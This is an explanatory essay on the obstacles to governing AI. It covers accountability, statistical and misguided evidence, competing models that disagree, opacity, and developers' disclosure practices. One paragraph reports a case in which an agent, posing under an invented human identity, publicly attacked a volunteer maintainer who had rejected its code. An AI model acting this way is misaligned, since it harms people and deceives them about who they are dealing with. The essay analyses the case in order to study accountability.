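# Why Modern AI Systems Are Hard to Govern: Limits of Knowledge, Contested Values and Untraceable Responsibility

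## The three concerns and what governing a technology requires

Governments use laws, licences, inspections and courts to control many technologies that most people cannot check for themselves, such as medicines, aircraft and pesticides. In the past few years they have begun to apply the same tools to artificial intelligence (AI), where they face three kinds of difficulty. *Epistemic* concerns are doubts about what anyone can know of an AI system, or about how well the evidence supports its outputs. *Normative* concerns are doubts about whether those outputs and their effects are acceptable, and by whose standard. *Traceability* concerns are about whether a harm can be traced to its cause and to the people responsible for it, which is often hard with AI.

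These headings come from the ethics of algorithms, a branch of philosophy, but they also suit regulators. Governing anything requires information, a standard, and someone who is accountable for what happens.

### What an authority needs

In *The Government of Risk* (2001), the regulation scholars Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin compared nine British regimes for controlling risks, including dangerous dogs, radon gas in homes, accidents on local roads and pesticide residues in drinking water. They found no uniform approach, according to the *Brief book review* (2019) on the blog Regulatory Frontlines, but could analyse every regime using the same three components: information-gathering, standard-setting and behaviour modification.

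The legal scholar Colin Scott restates the idea as a loop in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*. Any system of control, he writes, needs a standard or goal, some way of monitoring what is going on, and some action that brings the two back into line. A thermostat has a set temperature, a thermometer and a switch for the boiler, and the switch is useless without the thermometer. In government, different bodies often do these jobs. In most OECD countries, legislatures make the rules, while departments, specialist agencies and private bodies monitor and courts impose the penalties. Scott adds that real regimes often fall short of the model, with incomplete monitoring and patchy enforcement. Regulation is therefore ordinarily imperfect, and AI regulation has to be compared with that rather than with an ideal.

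Corrective action must be directed at someone. A law about dangerous dogs, for example, has to work through their owners, because a dog cannot read a statute or pay a fine. The relationship between the authority and such an owner is usually called accountability, and most writing on AI takes its definition from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he writes that an actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, court, audit office or journalist.

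Scholars have argued over whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences, even if they do not follow in every case, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still obtain redress. He also does not count transparency as accountability, because publishing documents helps a forum but does not ensure that any forum examines them. An AI company that publishes a long technical report on its product has been transparent, but it becomes accountable only if someone can question the report and act on the answers.

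Each of the three concerns about AI weakens one of these requirements. Epistemic concerns mean that those monitoring AI lack facts, normative concerns mean that people dispute the standard, and poor traceability means that the authority cannot tell whom to hold responsible. The way developers make AI has a lot to do with why it strains all three requirements at once.

### How a model is made, and who handles it

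Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows. If a bank's program rejects every applicant whose debts exceed 40% of income, somebody typed that rule, and an inspector can find it in the code. The core of a modern AI system, by contrast, is a *model*, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that nobody types in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that such models acquire their abilities from data, not from hand-written instructions.

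Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units. Each parameter (or "weight") sets the strength of a connection between two units. During training, a computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process with the next example. Language models are first trained to predict the next fragment of a text. This stage, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

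Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training. They use chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which gives a positive signal for desirable outputs and a negative one for undesirable outputs. Human raters supply some of these signals. In mathematics and programming, a computer can supply them by checking the answer.

The developers therefore choose the data, the exercise and the feedback, but the training process sets the parameters. An inspector who obtained every parameter would have a complete and exact description of the model but still not know why it recommends refusing a loan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood" and that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary.

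People usually use a model as part of an *AI system*, which also includes the instructions, filters, tools and interface around the model. In the Report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. The same model can behave differently in two systems, for instance because only one of them has a filter. An *AI agent* is a system that takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Developers build one by adding software that lets the model plan, keep notes, browse the web and operate a computer.

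Several parties are involved in building and using an AI system. The *developer* trains the model and makes it available. The *deployer* puts a system to use, as a shop does when it runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. For an agent, the deployer is also whoever sets it running. The *user* types the requests or reads the results. One company can be both developer and deployer, and one person can be both deployer and user. A person affected by the output, such as a job applicant, may have none of these roles and may not know that a system was involved.

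### The map of 2016

In 2016 Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues reviewed the literature on the ethics of algorithms and identified six concerns, which they derived from how decision-making algorithms work. Such an algorithm turns data into evidence for a conclusion, and that conclusion then prompts an action, which may be ethically significant. Because this process is complex and partly automatic, it also becomes harder to apportion responsibility for the effects. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* restates the six concerns for AI systems.

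| Concern | Kind | What is in doubt | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | Epistemic | Whether a statistical pattern is good enough to act on | Unjustified actions |
| Inscrutable evidence | Epistemic | How the data led to the conclusion | Opacity |
| Misguided evidence | Epistemic | Whether the data were sound and neutral to begin with | Bias |
| Unfair outcomes | Normative | Whether the action treats people acceptably | Discrimination |
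| Transformative effects | Normative | How the system changes people's choices, privacy and picture of the world | Loss of autonomy and privacy |
| Traceability | Both | What caused a harm, and who is responsible | Disputes over moral responsibility |

Better evidence does not resolve the normative concerns. An action can be discriminatory solely because of its effect on a protected group, as the Council of Europe points out, even when the evidence behind it is conclusive, open to scrutiny and well founded. Transformative effects are harder to spot because they may involve no obvious harm. A recommendation system that leaves out whatever a reader seems unlikely to enjoy may satisfy every reader while narrowing what they know.

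Traceability applies to all of the other five because trouble with any of them raises the questions of what went wrong and who or what was responsible. The answer may involve programmers, the organisation using the system, its users and the software itself, and sometimes several systems interacting faster than people can follow.

Five years later, in *The Ethics of Algorithms* (2021), Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues reviewed newer work to test whether the map still fitted. They searched four databases for work published between November 2016 and March 2020 and found 4,891 unique papers, many of them purely technical. They narrowed these to 180 by title and abstract, excluded 62 as off-topic, and reviewed the remaining 118 in full, adding 37 other articles and books for detail. They kept all six categories and named one omission, the growing literature on using AI for social good.

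This support is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The reviewers belonged to the research group that had produced the map, and their search terms, which included "traceability", "fairness", "autonomy" and "transparency", came largely from the map itself. Such a search will find many papers that fit the categories but may miss problems described in other terms. The review shows that the categories could easily accommodate a fast-growing literature, but not that they are complete. It also stopped in March 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

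### General-purpose models and agents

Mittelstadt and colleagues had profiling and scoring algorithms in mind. Each performs one task, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay, and an auditor can later compare its scores with what borrowers did. A general-purpose model may draft contracts, write software and screen job applicants in different offices. Its developer cannot test every use in advance, and a standard that suits one use may make no sense for another. The literature on such models soon grew large enough for its own survey, *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024).

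General-purpose models have also separated the organisation that makes a decision from the one that controls the model used to make it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how this separation affects an audit. He built a mock investment tool in which language models decided whether to fund start-ups and how much money to give them. He kept the pitches the same and varied only the founders' names and universities. He ran the test in September 2025 and twice more in the autumn of 2026, with 248,400 queries in all.

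Within the year, the providers had retired two of the four models from the first round and withdrawn a third from the route he had used. The fourth was still available under its old name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Every model favoured those founders in every round, so the bias persisted as models were replaced, but the measurements of it went out of date. Since 2023, New York City has required independent bias audits of AI hiring tools, and it accepts a result as evidence for up to a year, while the providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes.

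The study could compare only one model with an earlier version of itself, so it cannot show how common such drift is, but its point about accountability does not depend on the rate. Bovens's definition requires an actor to explain its conduct, and Facchini argues that this tacitly assumes the actor also controls the system it is explaining. But a deployer that rents a model has to answer for a system that another company can change without notice.

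Agents are hard to fit into the 2016 map at a different point, the step from evidence to action. The map allowed for partly autonomous algorithms, but typically a person or an institution received a score and acted on it. An agent can take a long series of actions without anyone checking its intermediate conclusions. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines a case involving OpenClaw, free software for running agents. A volunteer maintainer of an open-source project rejected a code change submitted by an agent, and the agent then publicly attacked him. It had been operating under an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified, which left the software as the only actor anyone could point to.

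Nguyen and colleagues conclude that under some arrangements no amount of effort can achieve accountability, though they accept that it may become possible once the arrangement changes. The case supports a narrower conclusion, because a person presumably set the agent running, and a rule tying every agent to a registered operator would have given the volunteer someone to pursue. Even with such a rule, some harms might leave nobody who deserves the blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap, but that is a separate question.

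The map's weakness is that it depicts a single algorithm feeding a single decision. Its three headings are sounder because they correspond to what an authority has to do to govern a technology, which is the same for a credit score and an AI agent.

### One loan refusal

Suppose a bank rents a language model from its developer and builds it into a system that reads loan applications. The system recommends refusing one applicant, a loan officer follows the recommendation, and the applicant complains to a regulator.

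The regulator has to find out why the system recommended refusal. The recommendation may rest on a pattern that holds for borrowers in general but not for this one, which would make the evidence inconclusive. The evidence is also inscrutable, because nobody at the bank can explain how the details of the application led to the recommendation. It would be misguided as well if the credit record listed a debt that the applicant had paid off years ago.

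Now suppose that the record was correct and the prediction sound. The applicant's postcode may still have counted against her. Tsamados and colleagues note that postcodes can stand in for race even in a system that receives no information about race. Further testing of the model will not settle whether it is fair for a lender to rely on an accurate predictor that disadvantages one group more than others. The regulator needs a standard of fairness, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about which standard to use.

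If the regulator decides that the refusal was wrong, it must still work out who should answer for it. The officer relied on the system, the bank chose and configured it, the developer trained the model, and a data broker may have sold the bank the faulty record. According to research that Tsamados and colleagues cite, it is often impossible to trace personal data to its original source once it has entered the brokers' market. If the developer has replaced the model since the refusal, the bank cannot run the application again to see what happened.

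## Inconclusive and misguided evidence

Two of the regulator's doubts in the loan case are easy to confuse. Evidence is *inconclusive* when the data and the inference are sound but leave too much doubt to justify the action, as with a pattern that may not hold for this borrower. It is *misguided* when the data measure the wrong thing or misrepresent the world, as the faulty credit record does, so that even a faultless inference leads to a wrong conclusion.

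Inconclusive and misguided evidence need different remedies. A bank with inconclusive evidence about an applicant can look for more facts or take a milder step than refusal. If the evidence is misguided, more data of the same kind will only make the wrong answer more precise. The Council of Europe cites the programmers' rule "garbage in, garbage out".

Real cases can involve both inconclusive and misguided evidence. Tsamados and colleagues point out that learning algorithms generally find correlations, not causes, and that a correlation can come from how someone assembled the data. Their example is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group reverses in the combined data. A broker's customers might repay more often than other borrowers at every branch of a bank but less often overall, because the broker sends most of them to the branch with the riskiest loans.

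### What a flag is worth

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its AI system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent claims and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Of the 585 flagged claims, about 15% are fraudulent.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

P(fraud, given a flag) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

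The system flags 90% of fraudulent claims, and 15% of the claims it flags are fraudulent. These two figures are easy to confuse, but the second depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, about two thirds of the same system's flags would be correct. Overall accuracy is no guide either, because this system classifies about 95% of claims correctly, while one that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99%.

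A flagged claim is still fifteen times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim picked at random, which is a good reason to ask for receipts but not to accuse the claimant. Whether evidence is inconclusive therefore depends on what it will be used for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives a standard rule for trials, under which a court decides against a person only if the odds of guilt exceed the harm of wronging an innocent person divided by the harm of letting a guilty one go. Here the odds are 90 to 495, so refusing every flagged claim makes sense only if paying a fraudster is more than 5.5 times as bad as turning away an honest customer, and weighing those harms is a value judgement.

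### From the group to the person

A probability of 15% is too low for an accusation, but philosophers of law have long argued about whether even a high probability would be enough. In their gatecrasher case, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organisers issued no tickets and no witness can say who paid, so each spectator is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. By that standard, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

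In the blue bus case, a bus runs down a colour-blind woman in a town where the Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses. Most people feel that this figure alone should not make Blue Bus liable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments that confirm this.

Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, applies the worry to algorithms. He starts with a case in which 99 of the 100 inmates in a prison yard kill a guard and nobody knows which one took no part. Most scholars would not convict an inmate on that 99% probability, yet they would accept an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time, so their objection cannot be that the probability is too low. The philosopher Martin Smith proposed one possible reason, which is that an eyewitness's mistake needs a special explanation, such as bad light or a lie. No such explanation is needed if the inmate on trial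 turns out to be innocent, because one of the 100 had to be.

Holm argues that a risk score is the same kind of evidence as the 99%. If a model is accurate, a score of 9 out of 10 means that nine in ten people with the same recorded features have the predicted property. Holm thinks a decision-maker needs a justified belief about the individual, and a group's rate cannot justify one. On his view, a bank should not refuse a loan on a score alone, and a county should not use one to screen out a report of child mistreatment.

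Defenders of statistical evidence reply that all evidence works by putting people into classes. Trusting an eyewitness means relying on how often such witnesses are right, and psychologists have found that they are often wrong. Ross (2021), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, adds that courts already convict on statistics. In "cold hit" cases, the police find a suspect only by searching a DNA database, and there may be no other evidence. In one Irish case from 2017, the expert put the chance of an unrelated person sharing the profile at one in a billion. Ross also notes that an individual who is unsure can hedge, but a court has to find for one side. He would allow verdicts based on statistics in only some cases, and would exclude crime rates for demographic groups because their repeated use amounts to oppression. Krauss (2022), in *Statistical Evidence*, also defends statistical evidence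 as sufficient for a verdict in both criminal and civil cases.

However, the DNA cases may not help defenders of risk scores. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl argue that a DNA match can sometimes count as evidence about the individual under Smith's test, but that software predictions based on bare statistics remain a problem.

Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, objects to the gatecrasher and prison examples because they seem to assume that courts pick a defendant and then ask whether that person has done something or other, which courts do not do. The objection is fair for courts but weaker for software, since a screening system often does start with everyone in a database and look for people to suspect.

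There is also a strong practical case for scores. Studies since the 1920s have repeatedly found that simple statistical rules predict better than experts' judgement. Recht (2025) argues that this is true almost by definition when there are only a few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and the evaluator judges decisions by their average result. The dispute centres on the last condition. An insurer handling 10,000 claims can reasonably care about its average, but a claimant with only one claim wants a reason that applies to it.

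Holm's principle looks right for accusations and punishments, which concern what a particular person did. It is harder to accept for all allocations. One of his own examples is a system that matches human experts at detecting a blinding eye disease, in a country with too few specialists. Rejecting its results as merely statistical would leave more people blind, and the results are at least based on images of the patient's own eyes. Loans fall in between. A lender has to generalise, because nobody can witness a default that has not happened yet, but it can still let an applicant show why her case is an exception.

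### Equally good models that disagree

Developers can usually train many models that are about equally accurate overall but make their mistakes on different people, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. The same data can therefore often support several scores for one person, rather than the single correct score assumed so far.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example with 100 cases and four simple models. Each model gets 75 cases right, the most that any model of that type can. Yet any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and all four never agree on a case. The outcome in every case therefore depends on which model is chosen, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of them.

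They propose two measures. Both compare the model an organisation would normally deploy with every rival whose error rate is at most slightly higher, say by one percentage point. *Ambiguity* is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one rival. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if the organisation switched to one of these rivals.

Marx and colleagues computed ambiguity and discrepancy for eight American datasets on reoffending and failure to appear in court. One dataset came from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. They trained their own models on its 5,380 records, and the best was wrong about a third of the time. When they compared it with models whose error rates were up to one percentage point higher, they found an ambiguity of 44% and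 a discrepancy of 17%. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. It could also differ by race. In data on violent reoffending, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

These are worst-case figures. Ambiguity counts a person if even one of a vast number of rival models disagrees, and a typical switch of model would change fewer than 17% of predictions. Reoffending is also hard to predict, which leaves more room for disagreement. When there are only two possible predictions, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so discrepancy can never exceed the sum of their error rates. For a best model with 5% error, the maximum discrepancy would be 11%. But a casual check can miss much of the problem. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models with a standard tool and compared them, they found an ambiguity of only 10% on the same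 COMPAS data.

A second criterion may not settle the choice between models. In one study, researchers tried to break a tie by picking the model whose accuracy differed least between racial groups, but 102 models were still about equally good.

Later work extended the idea from yes-or-no predictions to risk scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates this with two models that make identical yes-or-no predictions, although one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A lender that only approves or refuses loans might never notice the difference, but one that sets interest rates by risk would charge that person very different amounts depending on which model it used.

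An applicant whom a bank refuses under these conditions has a real grievance, because the refusal depends partly on which of several equally good models the bank happened to choose. Marx and colleagues want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy alongside error rates. They also suggest that organisations consider giving people the favourable prediction when models conflict, or not deploying a model at all.

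### A good prediction of the wrong thing

In all these cases the models at least had the right target. The best-known case of a wrong target comes from American health care, where hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Because places are expensive, hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year.

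The study used the risk scores, diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At any given score, Black patients were sicker than white patients, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fair cut-off by replacing healthier white patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

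The algorithm used past insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, and it did this well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the hospital wanted to know who needed care, and Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to barriers such as transport and work commitments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' behaviour. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate Black patients' needs, and checking it against actual costs would not have exposed the error.

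To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
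| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three looked like reasonable tools by the usual measures, yet the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled between the first and the last.

Doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of risk. Obermeyer and colleagues call this a small correction, but by their own test the difference could easily be chance. Tsamados and colleagues describe *automation bias*, a general tendency for people to set aside their own assessment in favour of a computer's. Human review is therefore a weak safeguard if the reviewer sees mainly the score.

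The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the rest of the method. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The simple change greatly improved who gets a high score, but the result doesn't show whether anyone became healthier. The repair also depended on the researchers having the algorithm's inputs, its target and data on the patients' later health. Outsiders studying a commercial product seldom have all three.

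### Language models

Language models usually output sentences rather than scores, which makes inconclusive and misguided evidence harder to notice. In pre-training, what people have written serves as a proxy for what is true, much as cost was a proxy for need. It is a poor proxy where a misconception is popular or little has been written.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) take this argument furthest in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. A model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, the system draws one, and the process repeats. They argue that nothing in this procedure separates a true continuation from a false one. Confident false statements, often called hallucinations, would then be its normal product rather than a malfunction. They add that larger models only become more fluent, and that connecting a model to a search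 engine makes its answers more convincing but gives it no way to judge them.

This argument is overstated. Post-training on problems whose answers a computer can check favours correct answers over merely plausible ones, and a search tool gives the user a document to compare with the answer. The argument is stronger for questions that nobody can check automatically, such as what a contract clause implies or whether a witness sounds credible. Because it is based on how models work, deployers cannot use it to estimate how often a given system will be wrong.

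Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger case about missing inputs. A transcript leaves out tone of voice and gesture, so a model may treat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark. Recent models are better at recognising sarcasm and emotion, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite evidence that performance typically remains below human levels and drops sharply with cultural subtleties and messy real-world language. A company that uses a model to screen message transcripts for threats is relying on misguided evidence, however well the model reads them.

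The random draw also means that one model can give different answers to the same question. If it assigns 60% probability to one date for a treaty and 40% to another, two users may get different dates, each stated with equal confidence. Developers can make the system always choose the most likely fragment, which removes most of the variation but also hides the uncertainty. Asking the same question several times is a simple way to detect uncertainty, but matching answers are weak evidence of accuracy, since a model that has learned a common mistake may repeat it every time.

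It would help if models could report how sure they were. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that of all the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% are right. If only 70% are right, it is overconfident. The model's statement of confidence is itself generated text, so a developer has to test it against known answers like any other output. (Flawed test questions can spoil that comparison too.)

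Even good calibration has limits. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, 770 about geography and 230 about drug doses. If 762 of the geography answers and 138 of the dose answers are right, the total is 900 and the model looks calibrated. A hospital that relied on the 90% figure would expect one in ten dose answers to be wrong, but the actual rate would be four in ten.

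## Opacity and its kinds

When a bank cannot explain how the details of an application led to a refusal, its evidence is inscrutable, in the 2016 map's terms. Most writers now call this problem *opacity*, a lack of access to, or understanding of, the facts that explain why a system gave an output. It can arise even when the data are accurate and the prediction is right.

### Opaque to whom, and about what

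The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave an influential definition of opacity in 2009, writing about computer simulations in science. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) explains that he called a system opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it, which roughly means everything that matters for knowing why it behaves as it does. A lending system may therefore be opaque to the applicant and the loan officer but much less so to the engineer who set it up.

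The word "all" makes this definition demanding. Few drivers know everything relevant about their brakes, so brakes would count as opaque to nearly everyone. The definition is more useful once someone asks a specific question, because the question determines which facts are relevant. The refused applicant may want to know what she could change to get the loan, while the regulator wants to know whether postcodes affect thousands of decisions. The bank's test results might be enough for the regulator but useless to the applicant.

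*How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) sorts opacity by its cause, using examples such as spam filters and credit scoring. Companies and states keep some systems secret. Other systems are open to inspection, but most people lack the technical skill to read them. Even an expert with full access may not understand a machine learning model, because it combines a huge number of variables in ways that do not match the steps of human reasoning. The remedy depends on the cause. A disclosure rule can end secrecy, and an expert adviser can make up for a lack of skill, but neither removes the mismatch between the computation and human reasoning.

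Humphreys had a related idea, *essential* opacity, for systems whose relevant elements a person could not come to know at all. He meant practical limits of time, money and computing power, so a system that is essentially opaque today may not remain so. *Grounds for trust* (2019) contrasts this with the rival view that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, and argues that good engineering practice creates opacity too. Packaging code in modules, for instance, lets programmers use a component without knowing how it works. Poor engineering is an even less convincing explanation for the opacity of neural networks, since no programmer chose their parameters or could have documented the reasons for them.

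### The algorithm, the code and the run

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel 2019) distinguishes three things a person might know about a system: the algorithm it follows, how programmers wrote that algorithm in code, and what happened when the code ran on a particular occasion. For example, a bank's algorithm might refuse applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their annual income. Anyone can understand that rule, but only the code would reveal that a programmer had used monthly income instead. Even if the code is correct, a damaged file may have set one applicant's income to zero, and only a record of that run would show it.

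Knowing one of these does not guarantee knowing another. *Contextual Trust* (2023) points out that many programs can carry out the same algorithm, and that neither the algorithm nor the code includes the input data or the hardware. Creel's example of a run-level fault is a cosmic ray that corrupts a sensitive detector.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that philosophers still debate which features make neural networks opaque, and in what sense. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that the trained model is opaque but the training procedure is transparent, since students in a first course often write parts of it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) counts the learning process as opaque too, even to someone with full access to it. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because researchers know the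 rule by which each parameter changes during training but cannot explain why billions of such changes produced this model and not a different one.

Someone investigating a complaint may most need a record of the run that produced the decision. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll notes that engineers can make any system reproducible, including one that uses randomness. A bank that kept the exact input, the model and the random numbers could repeat last year's refusal and test what would have changed it. But if the bank rents the model, only the developer can keep the old version.

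### Three hard cases

Some developers publish all their models' parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run, copy and alter the models. Yet even experts with the parameters cannot fully follow the computation from a question to an answer. Humphreys later called part of this problem *representational* opacity. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains that the quantities a network constructs internally may have no clear meaning for specialists in the field. For example, a hand-made credit model uses one number for income and another for debt, but a number inside a neural network need not stand for anything a banker would recognise.

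Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that developers may replace a model within weeks or months, before anyone can finish a full review. They conclude that large models are opaque in principle as well as in practice. The claim about principle is too strong, because a model that nobody understands today could still be understandable, and research on models' internal computation has made some progress.

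Publishing a model's parameters also leaves much about it undisclosed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Most "open" models are therefore opaque for two of Burrell's reasons, both secrecy and mismatch. A Swiss public consortium has shown that fuller disclosure is possible by releasing a national model with its data and training code, but even that would not make the model's reasoning easy to follow.

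COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, is close to the opposite case. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes it as a statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess if the company did not protect its method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method but let judges continue to use the scores, provided that they came with written warnings about the tool's limitations and that judges did not treat them as decisive. An order to disclose the method would have removed most of the opacity. Research cited by Rost found COMPAS only marginally better than untrained volunteers at predicting reoffending, so the secrecy was not protecting an unusually powerful method.

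Suppose a benefits office follows 200,000 written rules, all public and in plain language. None of Burrell's causes applies, because the rules aren't secret, every reader has the skill to understand them, and they involve no difficult mathematics. Humphreys's essential opacity does apply, because no one has time to read all the rules. How much this matters depends on the question. A clerk who wants to know why the office refused one claim can look up the few rules that applied to it. Determining whether some combination of rules disadvantages part-time workers would be far harder.

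The office could still divide the reading among a hundred clerks or have a computer search the text. Dividing a neural network among a hundred experts would achieve little, because a single parameter means almost nothing on its own. Large models are both long and unintelligible, and these are separate obstacles.

### What developers keep to themselves

Companies also withhold many facts that they could state in a sentence. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project based at Stanford, measures how much the developers of foundation models (general-purpose models on which others can build) disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), checked 13 companies for 100 pieces of information about themselves and their flagship models, and gave a point for each one disclosed.

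The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. All three sell mainly to businesses. Developers of better-known models did worse, with 46 for Anthropic, 41 for Google, 35 for OpenAI and 31 for Meta. Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14.

| Information | Companies that disclose it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
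| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published on release | 4 |
| Tests of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Computing power used in the final training run | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the ability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Detailed figures on how much people use the model | 0 |

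The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41. The scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers made many criteria stricter, added new ones and left only nine of the 100 unchanged. But there are other signs of a retreat. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's results summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

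Wan and colleagues suggest some reasons why companies disclose so little. Copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data, and they may regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. Good results on ability tests help them advertise, but published evidence of risks could help someone sue them. Secrecy is still avoidable, since IBM earned every available point for disclosing how it built its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. But IBM's customers have more reason to ask for such information, and the developers whose models are thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about it. IBM's example may therefore be weak evidence of what the leading developers would do voluntarily.

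The index has a significant gap in its coverage of internal use. It includes questions about a company's own products and how it divides computing power among its teams, but it scores a flagship model already released. A company could score highly while revealing very little about a more capable model that only its staff can use.

### What the law makes them disclose

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, with penalties due to start a year later. Developers must also keep technical documentation, but this is mainly for regulators and companies that build on the model. Wan and colleagues conclude that the Act requires little disclosure to the public. A code of practice written for the Act encourages companies to consider publishing more. The Act also creates a right to an explanation of some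 decisions, though Rost notes that the scope and enforceability of this right remain unclear.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. As Rost points out, the law covers reporting and gives the state no authority over deployment. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

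The California and New York acts concern catastrophic risks, so they do not cover a wrongly refused loan. Older American credit laws do require lenders to notify applicants of adverse decisions, but a bank that rents a model can tell them only what it knows.

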